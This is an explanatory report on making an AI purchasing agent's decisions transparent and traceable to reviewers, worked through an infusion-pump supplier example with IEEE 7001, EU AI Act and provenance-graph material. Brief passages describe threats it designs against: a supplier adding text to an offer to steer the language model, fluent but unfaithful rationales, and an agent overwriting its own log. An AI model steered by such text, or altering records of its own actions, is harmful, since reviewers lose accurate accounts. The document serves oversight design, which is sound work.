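# Making a Deliberative AI Agent's Decisions Transparent and Traceable to Human Reviewers

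## Deliberative agents and the meaning of transparency and traceability

A deliberative AI agent is a computer system that represents several possible courses of action, predicts or judges what each would lead to, and chooses among them according to its goals. Examples range from simple cases, such as a route planner that compares three roads, to harder ones, such as a program that reads suppliers' offers and recommends one to a hospital. Many such agents give each option a single composite score and pick the option with the highest.

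Someone usually has to answer for the agent's choice, whether the manager who approves it or an auditor who looks at it a year later. That person is the reviewer, and how well they can do the job depends largely on the agent's transparency and traceability. Transparency is the degree to which the people concerned can get true and usable information about how the agent decides. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back, step by step, to the data, rules and actions that produced it. Engineers first developed both ideas on earlier systems, where they were much easier to achieve.

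### From explicit goals to generated text

A deliberative agent in the older sense keeps an internal model of the world and uses it to plan ahead, in a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with the reactive agent, which has no such model and responds simply to each stimulus, one action at a time. Hybrid agents combine reflexes with planning. Reactive designs became more common in the 1980s because logical reasoning over a symbolic model was often too slow for a changing environment, and Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that worked without a central model. The difference matters to a reviewer because a purely reactive agent never weighed any alternatives that the reviewer could ask about.

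The most widely used deliberative design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes it using OASIS, an air-traffic system then under test at Sydney airport. Beliefs, desires and intentions are names for parts of the program's state. Beliefs hold its information about the environment, such as the wind readings that some aircraft send in. Desires hold its objectives and their priorities, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and keeping the runway as busy as possible. These objectives may conflict. Intentions hold the current course of action. Rao and Georgeff added them because recomputing the best choice whenever the wind changes takes time that the system needs for acting, while never recomputing it means carrying on with a plan after the facts have changed. A stored intention lets the program keep to its choice until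 something significant happens.

Rao and Georgeff build on ordinary decision theory. They start from a tree with points where the system picks an action, points where the environment determines what happens with some probability, and a payoff at the end of every path. A deliberation function then selects a path. It may maximise expected utility by multiplying each outcome's payoff by its probability, adding up the products for each option and choosing the option with the largest sum. Or it may apply maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The two rules can select different options from the same tree, so a reviewer who knows every belief and payoff also needs to know the rule to explain the agent's choice.

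BDI agents suit human review because their beliefs, goals and plans are explicit data. A log records them, and on request an algorithm selects the ones that explain an action. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives a hypothetical example for a design that had not yet been built. A rover inspecting a nuclear waste store is heading for waypoint B but turns off to waypoint C, and the operator asks why. A separate explainer component builds the answer from the same items that triggered the change of plan, namely the sensor reading, the resulting belief that an obstacle lies ahead and the rule against collisions.

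Such an answer can still be wrong about the world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) stresses that an agent's beliefs may be incomplete or incorrect. Its mathematical checks therefore aim to show that an agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe, which is a weaker claim than that nothing unsafe ever happens. If the rover mistook a shadow for an obstacle, its explanation is still an accurate account of its decision. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching a picture of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check.

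Today's agents mostly run on large language models, neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) calls language-model agents that use software tools the dominant kind. These agents come from a different line of work than BDI agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places BDI agents in the tradition of logic and cognitive science, and assistants such as Siri or coding tools in that of engineering, which uses agents to get routine tasks done. Developers usually wrap the model in software that supplies a role description, a memory, a way of breaking tasks into steps, and tools such as web search.

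A language model's own knowledge is stored in the numerical weights of its network, so a reviewer cannot open a list of its beliefs. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, in which an engineer could add a fact, find it later and trace the conclusions the system drew from it. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the statement for the rest of the session, but its weights do not change.

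*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the BDI vocabulary to language-model agents: beliefs become memory and world state, desires become goals and constraints, and intentions become active plans and tool calls. This gives designers a useful list of things to store outside the model, but the parallel is loose. The selection step in a BDI program reads the stored beliefs directly, whereas a language-model agent's memory is only one of many inputs to a network. The options, the judgements of them and the stated reasons may all be text that the network generated, and a sentence that begins "I chose B because" is produced by the same process as any other. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* seems right to let the model propose beliefs and draft plans but require the surrounding software to adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules.

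### What an agent should be able to explain

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, set out what people should demand of an agent that works for a long time with little supervision and has to account for itself afterwards. Their model is a military robot at a debriefing. They ask for four abilities:

- to explain the decisions made in planning, including the alternatives considered, what the agent expected of each, and why it preferred one;
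- to report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as needed, and how they relate to its goals and plans;
- to explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and to discuss what it would have done in other situations;
- to put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

For a purchase or any other choice among rival offers, the first ability matters most, and an agent that keeps only its final answer cannot have it. Langley and colleagues therefore require an episodic memory that stores the states, actions and values the agent considered and its reasons for selecting some over others. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) gives nearly the same list nine years later: the state of the world at each decision point, the options considered and taken with their justifications, and the results observed. It does not settle how to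 tell when such a record is complete enough, and it notes that the person who asks for an account and the one who must give it may disagree about what is relevant.

Langley and colleagues warn that an agent might have all four abilities and still give poor explanations. They propose asking people how clear and suitable the agent's answers are, and testing more objectively whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict its behaviour in future situations.

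Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that an agent's explanation must give the real reasons for its decision, not a plausible rationalisation after the fact. The agent must therefore decide in transparent ways, and opaque policies learned from large training sets will not suffice. Taken literally, this requirement rules out most agents now in use. A designer can partly meet it by using the language model to gather information and draft options, then making the choice in an explicit step such as a weighted sum. Langley notes that numerical functions of this sort show how a plan handles trade-offs. However, this makes only the last step transparent. If the model also generated the numbers that go into the sum, the reasons for those numbers remain opaque.

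### Four properties that come apart

Terms in this field are used inconsistently. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found no agreement on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, the American standards institute NIST distinguishes the terms by the question each one answers. Transparency answers what happened, explainability answers how, and interpretability answers why. The scheme doesn't cover whether the answers are true, which is where a reviewer most needs help.

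Transparency, traceability, interpretability, and explanation are distinct, and any one can be present without another. The first two are defined above. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a system's output or the rule behind it. An explanation is an account, for a particular audience, of why a decision was reached.

A decision can be traceable without being transparent to the person reviewing it. The software around an agent can record every input, tool call, output and action as the run proceeds, and this record is the trace. Vineis and colleagues observe that traces are often too long and complex to inspect, especially for people without technical training. An engineer with enough time could follow a decision back through the trace, but the decision would remain opaque to a purchasing officer who must sign off on it by Friday.

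A log can also fail because its records are not linked to the decision they are meant to support. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software pipeline that approved the promotion of an AI system based on fourteen evidence records. In all fourteen, the field that should have identified the tested version was empty, so there was no way to connect the records with the system that was approved. The international software standard quoted in the paper defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between entities, such as a requirement and its verification. By that definition, a log's traceability depends on these links, regardless of how many records it contains.

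An explanation can also be clear but false. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model's fluent rationales may not reflect the computations that generated its output. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) reserves the word "justification" for an argument that the user should accept a decision, which need not be connected to how the system reached it. Transparency, in this scheme, requires an account that the intended user can understand and that is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the process that produced the decision. A justification that is not faithful may still be a sound argument, but a reviewer cannot rely on it to find a bad input or predict what the agent will do next time.

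A rule can also be easy to interpret even when its inputs have no recorded history. Anyone with a calculator can check a weighted sum of three numbers, but the check is of little use if nobody recorded where the numbers came from. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also asks for the history of the system itself, including how people created it and for what purpose. For a composite score, that history includes who set the weights.

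Reviewers need different kinds of transparency for different tasks. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who separates knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of how the code realises it, and of how the program ran on one occasion. Someone who must approve a single purchase mainly needs the third kind, and methods that explain single predictions do not provide it well. In the experiments of *From Features to Actions* (2026), methods that rank input features by importance gave stable rankings for one-step predictions (rank correlation 0.86) but could not reliably diagnose failures in agents that act over many steps. Scoring the agents' traces against a rubric did locate the breakdowns, and showed that inconsistent tracking of the state of the task was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones.

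Finally, a decision can be transparent, traceable, interpretable and well explained, and still be a bad one. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. Azarang uses "justifiability" for the missing element, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step. Provenance (where a thing came from) and traceability supply material for that judgement, but only a test of justifiability can find a step unjustified, and with a deliberative agent the reviewer has to make that finding.

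### Three infusion pumps

Suppose a hospital needs new infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. It asks an agent built on a language model to recommend one of three suppliers. The agent judges them on faults per 1,000 device-years (1,000 pumps in use for one year), price per pump, and delivery time.

| Supplier | Faults per 1,000 device-years | Price | Delivery |
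|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | €2,600 | 8 weeks |
| B | 6 | €1,400 | 4 weeks |
| C | 4 | €2,000 | 10 weeks |

Faults, euros and weeks cannot be added together, so the agent first normalises each criterion, converting it to a common scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges are fixed at 0 to 10 faults, €1,000 to €3,000, and 0 to 20 weeks. B's price is a fifth of the way from €1,000 to €3,000, so its price score is 0.8. The agent then multiplies each score by its weight (0.5 for faults, 0.3 for price and 0.2 for delivery) and adds the results. For B, the sum is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.60.

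| Supplier | Fault score (weight 0.5) | Price score (0.3) | Delivery score (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The agent recommends supplier B, which has the worst safety record of the three and three times A's fault rate. The arithmetic is correct. Safety carries half the weight, but B's low price and quick delivery make up for its faults, and it scores 0.02 higher than A.

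A reviewer who receives only "B, 0.60" cannot know any of this. Even with both tables, the reviewer cannot tell which document the figure of six faults came from, whether the model made it up, or whether it uses the same definition of a fault as A's two. The tables also don't show whether the agent dropped a fourth supplier before drawing up the table, who chose the weights, or why the price scale ends at €3,000. If a paragraph of reasons accompanies the recommendation, the reviewer still cannot tell whether those reasons affected the result.

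Most people will probably first ask, "Why B and not A?" Luckcuck and colleagues expect operators to ask about past actions in this contrastive form, and Rosenfeld and Richardson trace the idea to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that every explanation answers a why-question that compares possibilities. People will probably next ask how small a change in the data or the weights would have put A ahead. Someone on the ward may well ask whether there is a fault rate that no discount should offset.

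## Deciding who must be able to see what

Different people will ask about the same run of the agent, and they need different answers. The officer who signs the order for infusion pumps has to judge whether supplier B is a sound choice while there is still time to refuse. The auditor who examines the order a year later wants to establish whether the hospital followed its own rules, and supplier A, which lost by 0.02, wants to know why. A designer should write these needs down before building the agent, because nobody can recover afterwards what the software never recorded. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language-model agents, calls after-the-fact explanations fragile for this reason.

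*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, offers a usable form for such a document, a table that gives each role a goal, the transparency it needs, the metrics that serve it and the output it receives. An engineer tracing the origin of a false statement gets a claim-by-claim breakdown, while a compliance officer gets an audit file with scores for whole batches. But all its roles belong to people who work with the system. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data-protection regulator, also lists the people affected by a decision, and notes that each group may need a different level of detail.

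Designers should also state why they are showing information to reviewers. *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), calls for an agent to expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions "at a depth suitable to inform oversight and to build trust". Those two aims conflict whenever the agent is doing badly, because accurate information should lower the reviewer's trust. Oversight should come first for a reviewer who has to answer for the result.

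### Six properties to require and test

Testing for faithfulness guards against explanations that are plausible but false. The tester changes something that the explanation names as decisive and runs the agent again. For example, if the agent says it chose B for its low price, the tester can raise that price from €1,400 to €1,600. This cuts B's total to 0.57, so A should now lead with 0.58. If the agent still recommends B, it either did not use the table or did not decide for the reason it gave. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester needs to run each version several times.

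An accurate explanation can still omit the most important fact, such as that the agent dropped a fourth supplier at the start. Completeness rules out such omissions, but nobody can test it from the record alone, because a missing entry leaves no trace. The tester needs a separate count of the offers. In a trial, the hospital can send the agent four offers, one of them unreadable, and check that the record shows all four and a reason for excluding the unreadable one. In live use, it can compare the record with the offers in the purchasing department's mailbox.

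The person reviewing a decision has to be able to verify it. A purchasing officer cannot check a figure against a source that only an engineer can open. The officer should be able to confirm the figure without relying on the agent's word, using the access rights, skills and time that officers actually have. A good test is to plant an error, such as changing B's fault rate from six to two in the table but not in the source document, and count how many officers find it.

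Readers can be misled by information that is true and open to inspection if they misunderstand it, so it must also be intelligible. Asking officers whether an explanation was clear is a poor test of this, because people often feel they understand something when they don't. It is better to ask questions with known answers, such as which supplier has the most faults and which would win if only faults counted.

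How soon a reviewer needs a report depends on the reviewer's job. A report that arrives after the hospital has signed is useless to the officer approving the purchase, but it may be enough for an auditor. The designer can test whether reports arrive early enough by running a mock purchase in which the officer tries to stop the order, and measuring how much time was left. When an agent acts many times a minute, nobody can review each act beforehand, so the designer has to limit what the agent may do without approval instead.

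The record needs protection against alteration. An official facing a complaint might change the weights afterwards, and an agent with write access to its own log might overwrite part of it. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. To test this safeguard, a tester uses the access rights that the agent and its administrators hold to alter one figure and delete one entry in a copy of the record, then checks that an alarm follows. A hash stored beside the log fails this test because whoever edits the log can also compute a new hash. Even a securely stored hash can show only that the record has not changed since the hash was computed, not that it was accurate to begin with.

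No single document can have all six properties for every reader, because any page short enough for the officer to absorb leaves out most of the trace. Raza and colleagues propose a layered approach, in which the software derives a short summary for the user, debugging data for the developer and signed evidence for the auditor from one underlying record. This seems right, provided that every statement in the summary links to the entry behind it, so that readers can check it.

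### Turning transparency into levels

IEEE, the international engineering association, has published a standard that makes such requirements testable. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, IEEE 7001-2021 sets out five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the wider public, certifiers, investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. The AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7001-2021* entry notes that it is free to read. The OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021* entry lists medical diagnosis systems and chatbots among the systems the standard covers, so a purchasing agent falls within its scope.

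Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft and the thinking behind it. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder that is honest, bears on the causes of an action or decision, and comes in a form meaningful to that person. Each level is then a property that an assessor finds either present or absent. In abbreviated form, and as worded for robots, the draft levels for two of the groups are these:

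| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
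| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it, but a designer may give users level 2 without level 1. The other groups have their own levels. Members of the public should first be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and then learn what data it collects. Certifiers start with documents showing how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may need source code and details of where the training data came from. The levels for expert witnesses concern the maker's conduct, rising from certified quality management to an ethical risk assessment and then to full audit trails.

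A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the claim that an agent complies. The whole profile is more useful, with a reason for each level chosen or left out. Winfield and colleagues show how to write one for an imaginary company that designs a cleaning robot for hospitals. The company decides against levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It settles for level 3 for investigators because the robot does not learn. The same reasoning leads to the opposite result for the pump agent. Its whole task is choosing among offers, so its users need answers to "why" and "what if" questions, and its investigators need the reasons for its choices.

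Now that agents use language models, meeting these levels is weaker evidence of transparency. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues placed levels 3 and 4 for users beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer any "why" question fluently, so an assessor who only checks that the function exists will find it. It is much harder to establish whether the answer is honest, as the definition requires. Level 4 for investigators has the same weakness, because a log of "reasons" may contain only text that the model generated about itself. Assessors of agents built on language models therefore have to test the faithfulness of the explanations as well as check the level.

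*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) finds that the standard's own worked assessment of a medical diagnosis system also lacks checks on whether explanations indicate the system's confidence and whether the system can answer contrastive questions. For the pumps, this would leave the agent's ability to answer "Why B and not A?" unchecked. The scoresheet does not sort its requirements by stakeholder because the groups overlap. They do, since an approving officer may have to testify later, but a purchasing agent still needs the roles because a list without them cannot settle who may see B's price.

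### What the Raza survey adds for agents

IEEE 7001 does not specify which parts of an agent's run to record. Raza and colleagues list seven: the goal, beliefs (including retrieved facts), plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies such as safety rules, and outcomes. They hold that anything able to influence later behaviour should be observable to the people who need it. Plans include the alternatives the agent rejected, such as the losing offers in a purchase. The list is one of five axes in their scheme. The other four are why someone needs transparency, how the designer provides it, when, and for whom.

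Their most practical proposal is the minimal explanation packet, a record that the software assembles for each decision. It contains:

- a short summary of the plan, with the main decision points and rejected alternatives;
- references to the evidence, with identifiers and hashes of the sources;
- the inputs, outputs and errors of each tool;
- any safety rules that the run triggered, and any disparities between groups of people;
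- signatures and times;
- an estimate of the energy and computing used.

Before releasing a decision, the software also checks that the packet's signatures are valid, that its hashes match the trace, that agreement between the plan and the trace meets a chosen threshold, and that any disparity between groups stays below a second threshold. If a check fails, the software flags the decision, notifies a person and rolls back. A related readiness score, for use before deployment, is the share of required fields that the software both fills in and protects cryptographically. Such a check would have caught the empty version fields in Azarang's evidence records.

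For faithfulness, Raza and colleagues suggest a simple formula. Let *D*<sub>cite</sub> be the documents the agent cites and *D*<sub>ret</sub> those that it retrieved according to the trace. The score is

|*D*<sub>cite</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>ret</sub>| / max(1, |*D*<sub>cite</sub>|),

the share of citations that point to documents the agent really fetched. If the pump agent cites four documents and the trace shows that it opened three of them, it scores 0.75. An agent that cites nothing scores 0. The measure is cheap and catches invented sources, but it is a weak test of faithfulness. An agent could fetch a safety report, cite it and choose on price alone, and it would still score 1.

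The gate needs adapting for a purchase. Because a hospital cannot roll back a signed contract, the gate must come before the officer's approval. A disparity measure designed for groups of people is of little use with three suppliers. It would be more useful to check that the agent applied the same definition of a fault to each supplier. Raza and colleagues do not set the thresholds, and they acknowledge that the framework is conceptual and that no user study or deployment has yet shown it to improve transparency. They also cite Article 62 of the EU's AI Act for incident reports, which matches the 2021 proposal, but the adopted Act puts that duty in Article 73.

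### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, applies its main transparency duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it, such as a hospital that buys an agent.

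artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must allow risky situations and substantial modifications to be identified, the system to be monitored on the market, and deployers to monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It does not expressly require a record of rejected options or reasons, although one can argue that traceability appropriate to a system that chooses must include them. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for an auditor who arrives after a year.

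Article 13 requires the provider to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, oversight measures, the handling of logs and, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. Deployers receive this information with the product, before the system makes any particular decision, so it describes the system in general.

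Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system in use be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Documents alone cannot satisfy the article, because these abilities also depend on the person and the situation. An officer who has the full trace but only ten minutes and no authority to refuse is not overseeing the system. Neither article specifies how to test whether its requirements are met. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) observed that the draft Act did not address how to account for the actual effects of explanations on users, and the adopted articles leave the measurement to standards and providers.

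Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions the right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not grant access to the trace, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Data-protection law contains a comparable right, on which the EU's Court of Justice has ruled.

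The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which include Articles 12 to 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that dates the regulation does not specifically address are unchanged, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among those postponed, so people may find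 the right hard to use before December 2027.

Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has commissioned and listed in its Official Journal, can presume that the system conforms to the law. The 2026 regulation says the preparation of these standards is delayed and urges the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time. Meanwhile, designers can use IEEE 7001 for levels of transparency, ISO/IEC 42001 for how an organisation manages AI, and a Danish Standards document that defines transparency as an explanation of how a system arrived at a conclusion. The Danish document notes that people can achieve this by reviewing the system's inference trace and the provenance of its data, which is close to the approach taken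 here. None of these is a harmonised standard under the Act, so following them brings no presumption of conformity.

The pump agent is probably not high-risk, since Annex III does not list buying equipment. The same software would be high-risk if the hospital used it to rank applicants for nursing posts. For the pumps, the more important law is the EU's directive on public procurement, 2014/24/EU, which applies if the hospital is a public body and the order is large enough. The directive normally requires buyers to publish the weights of their criteria in advance. If a losing bidder asks, they must explain within 15 days of the request why it lost and what relative advantages the winner had. They must also keep their documentation for at least three years. The AI Act's articles are still a reasonable template for meeting the officer's and auditor's needs.

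### Reasons for showing less

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency conflicts with security and privacy. Industry groups such as ITI, an interested party, have urged caution about broad transparency rules. Some of their objections are sound, but they concern who should see a record and when much more than whether the agent should keep one.

When suppliers compete, trade secrets limit what the hospital can disclose, and hiding one figure may not protect them. Suppose B's price is confidential but its fault rate and delivery time are public. If the hospital publishes its weights and scales and tells supplier A that B scored 0.60, A can subtract the 0.20 that B earned for faults and the 0.16 for delivery. That leaves 0.24 for price, from which A can work out B's price score of 0.8 and its price of €1,400. Rounding the total to two decimals would add an error of only about €33.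 So the hospital also has to withhold B's total and describe B's advantages in words.

The auditor can see everything but must keep it confidential. The 2026 regulation contains a similar compromise for proceedings before the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems. A company under investigation gets access to the file on negotiated terms that protect business secrets, and the AI Office sets the terms if the parties disagree.

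Publishing the scoring rule also encourages suppliers to tailor their offers to it, which is harmful for some criteria but not others. Supplier A could overtake B by cutting its price by €200, which would raise its total to 0.61 and save the hospital money. A could also reach 0.61 by promising delivery in five weeks instead of eight, but the hospital would gain nothing if the pumps still arrived in week eight. The remedy is a contractual penalty for late delivery. Keeping the weights secret would discourage the useful price cut as well as the empty promise. There is a better case for withholding the agent's exact instructions and its methods for detecting false claims, since a supplier who knew them could add text to its offer to steer the language model. Secrecy is a weak defence here, though, and the designer should assume that the instructions will leak.

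A trace can expose private information because the agent's sources may contain more than the agent needs. A report of a pump fault can name a patient or a nurse, and a complete trace would copy that name into a file the hospital keeps for years. The designer can store personal details separately, with their own access rules and deletion dates, and leave a reference to them in the trace. Raza and colleagues recommend this kind of selective disclosure so that protecting privacy does not leave reviewers with only a narrative.

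### Requirements for the pump agent

The table below applies this to the three readers. The time limits for the officer and the pass mark for the planted error are examples, and a hospital would set its own. The losing supplier is neither a user of the agent nor simply a member of the public, so it fits none of the five groups in IEEE 7001 well, and its column is based mainly on procurement law.

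| | Approving officer | Auditor | Losing supplier (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the hospital buy from B? | Did the agent and the officer follow the rules? | Why did we lose, and did the hospital read our offer correctly? |
| Must see | Both score tables, a warning that B has the most faults, excluded offers with reasons, who set the weights, and the source passage for each figure | The full trace, the versions of model, instructions and scoring rule, the packet the officer saw, and the officer's decision | Its own figures and scores, the weights and scales, the winner's name, and B's relative advantages in words |
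| When | Two working days before signing | On request, for at least three years after the award | Before bidding for the weights and scales; within 15 days of a written request for the rest |
| Withheld | Personal details in fault reports | Personal details, unless the inquiry needs them | B's total and confidential price, the agent's instructions, and personal details |
| IEEE 7001 level | Users, 3 and 4 | Investigators, 4 | No suitable group |
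| Test | In a trial, nine officers out of ten find a planted error in B's fault rate within 30 minutes | The auditor recomputes 0.60 from the stored inputs, accounts for every offer in the mailbox, and detects an altered copy of the log | The supplier recomputes its own 0.58 and can identify and challenge a wrong figure |

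## Recording a run so that a choice can be reconstructed

An auditor can recompute supplier B's total of 0.60 and account for every offer only if the software around the agent kept the right records during the run. A year later, B may have replaced its safety report, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model version that read the original. Many agents also discard the text the model worked from once a task ends. Running the agent again cannot replace missing records, because a second run shows only what the agent would do now.

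*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes proof that an organisation followed a procedure from evidence that lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the process was adequate to the risk. A signed order form proves that the officer approved the pumps, but it doesn't show whether the officer had seen B's fault rate.

### What to write down

| Record | For the pumps | What nobody can establish without it |
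|---|---|---|
| Data as read | A copy of B's safety report, with its version, its hash and the time the agent opened it | Whether the report gave six faults on that day |
| Tool calls and results | Every search, file access and calculation, with inputs, output and errors | Whether the agent opened the report or the model made the figure up |
| Options | Every offer received, including any that the agent dropped, with the step and the reason | Whether a better offer never reached the score table |
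| Criterion scores | All nine figures and their normalised scores | Which criteria put B ahead |
| Scoring rule | The weights and ranges, their version, who set them and when | Whether someone changed the weights after seeing the offers |
| Model and software | The exact model version, instructions, settings and tool versions | Whether a fault found later also affected this run |
| Permissions and approvals | What the agent had permission to do and under which policy; who approved the order, when, and on what document | Whether anyone had the authority to place the order |

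The software should save the data itself, since a link may later lead to a different file. It should also save the data in the form the model received. If a conversion program lost a column heading when it turned B's report into plain text, the model may have mistaken last year's faults for this year's, and the original file alone would not reveal the mistake.

Records of dropped options are the easiest to lose because no later step refers to them. One remedy is to number every offer when it arrives and have the software block the recommendation until each number has either a row in the score table or a recorded reason for exclusion.

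*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a minimal event record for approvals. It contains an identifier, the type of event, the actor, the related agent or human role, the policy and its version, the time, a reference to the previous record, a hash of the document, labels for relevance, and signatures. The hash in the pump record should identify the packet the officer saw, since the approval means little if that packet left out the warning about B's faults. For decisions made in a meeting, such as setting the weights, the record can add the participants, their arguments and any dissent.

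A complete record can still contain wrong data. In Solozobov's example, a payment that would score 0.85 for fraud risk on correct data scores 0.62 on stale data, below the threshold for review. Its record looks like that of a harmless payment. If B's safety report is two years out of date, the pump agent's record will likewise show six faults, with no sign that the report is old. Recording the period that each source covers lets a reviewer, or a simple program, spot outdated data.

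### Linking the records into a provenance graph

A list of records in time order does not show which figure came from which document. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, represents an agent's run as a provenance graph, a set of items joined by labelled links. It starts from PROV, a vocabulary published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. PROV has three types of item. Entities are things such as files, figures and messages. Activities, such as reading a file, happen over a period of time. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for activities, so the purchasing officer is also an agent in PROV.

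An ordinary log mixes these types. One line may hold a call to the file reader, the name of the file and the text that came back. To turn the log into a graph, the designer splits each such line into an activity (the call) and entities (the file and the text). The designer then links each activity to the entities it used, the entities it generated and the agent responsible for it. For B's fault figure, this produces a chain of four activities:

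| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | B's safety report, version 3 | "B: 6 faults per 1,000 device-years" | Language model |
| Score the offers | This figure and the eight others; scoring rule, version 2 | Totals of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.55 | Scoring program |
| Recommend | The three totals | A packet recommending B | Language model |
| Approve | The packet | A signed order | Purchasing officer |

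An auditor reads the table from the bottom up. The officer's approval generated the order and used the packet, the recommending step generated the packet and used the totals, and so on back to the report. This works only if each entity keeps the same identifier from row to row. Azarang's evidence records did not meet this requirement because their version fields were empty.

Wang and colleagues call these two links Use and Generate. They establish only that something went into a step or came out of it, and a step may use ten documents while depending on one. The survey therefore defines seven further relations:

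| Relation | Meaning | Pump example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The figure 6 comes from a table in B's report | Compare the two |
| Update | A new version replaces the old one in the same place | Version 2 of the scoring rule replaces version 1 | Log it, if the store numbers its versions |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | An error on opening a file leads to a second attempt | Log it, if the software itself started the step; otherwise rerun |
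| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item | The recommendation changes when B's price rises to €1,600 | Rerun with the item changed or removed, or track the flow of information |
| Support | An item gives good reason to believe a claim | B's report bears out the figure 6 | A person or model judges the content against an agreed standard |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | A regulator's notice gives B nine faults for the same year | As for Support |
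| Invalidate | A later item of equal or greater authority makes an earlier one unusable, though its record stays | B issues a corrected report | As for Support, with a check of dates and authority |

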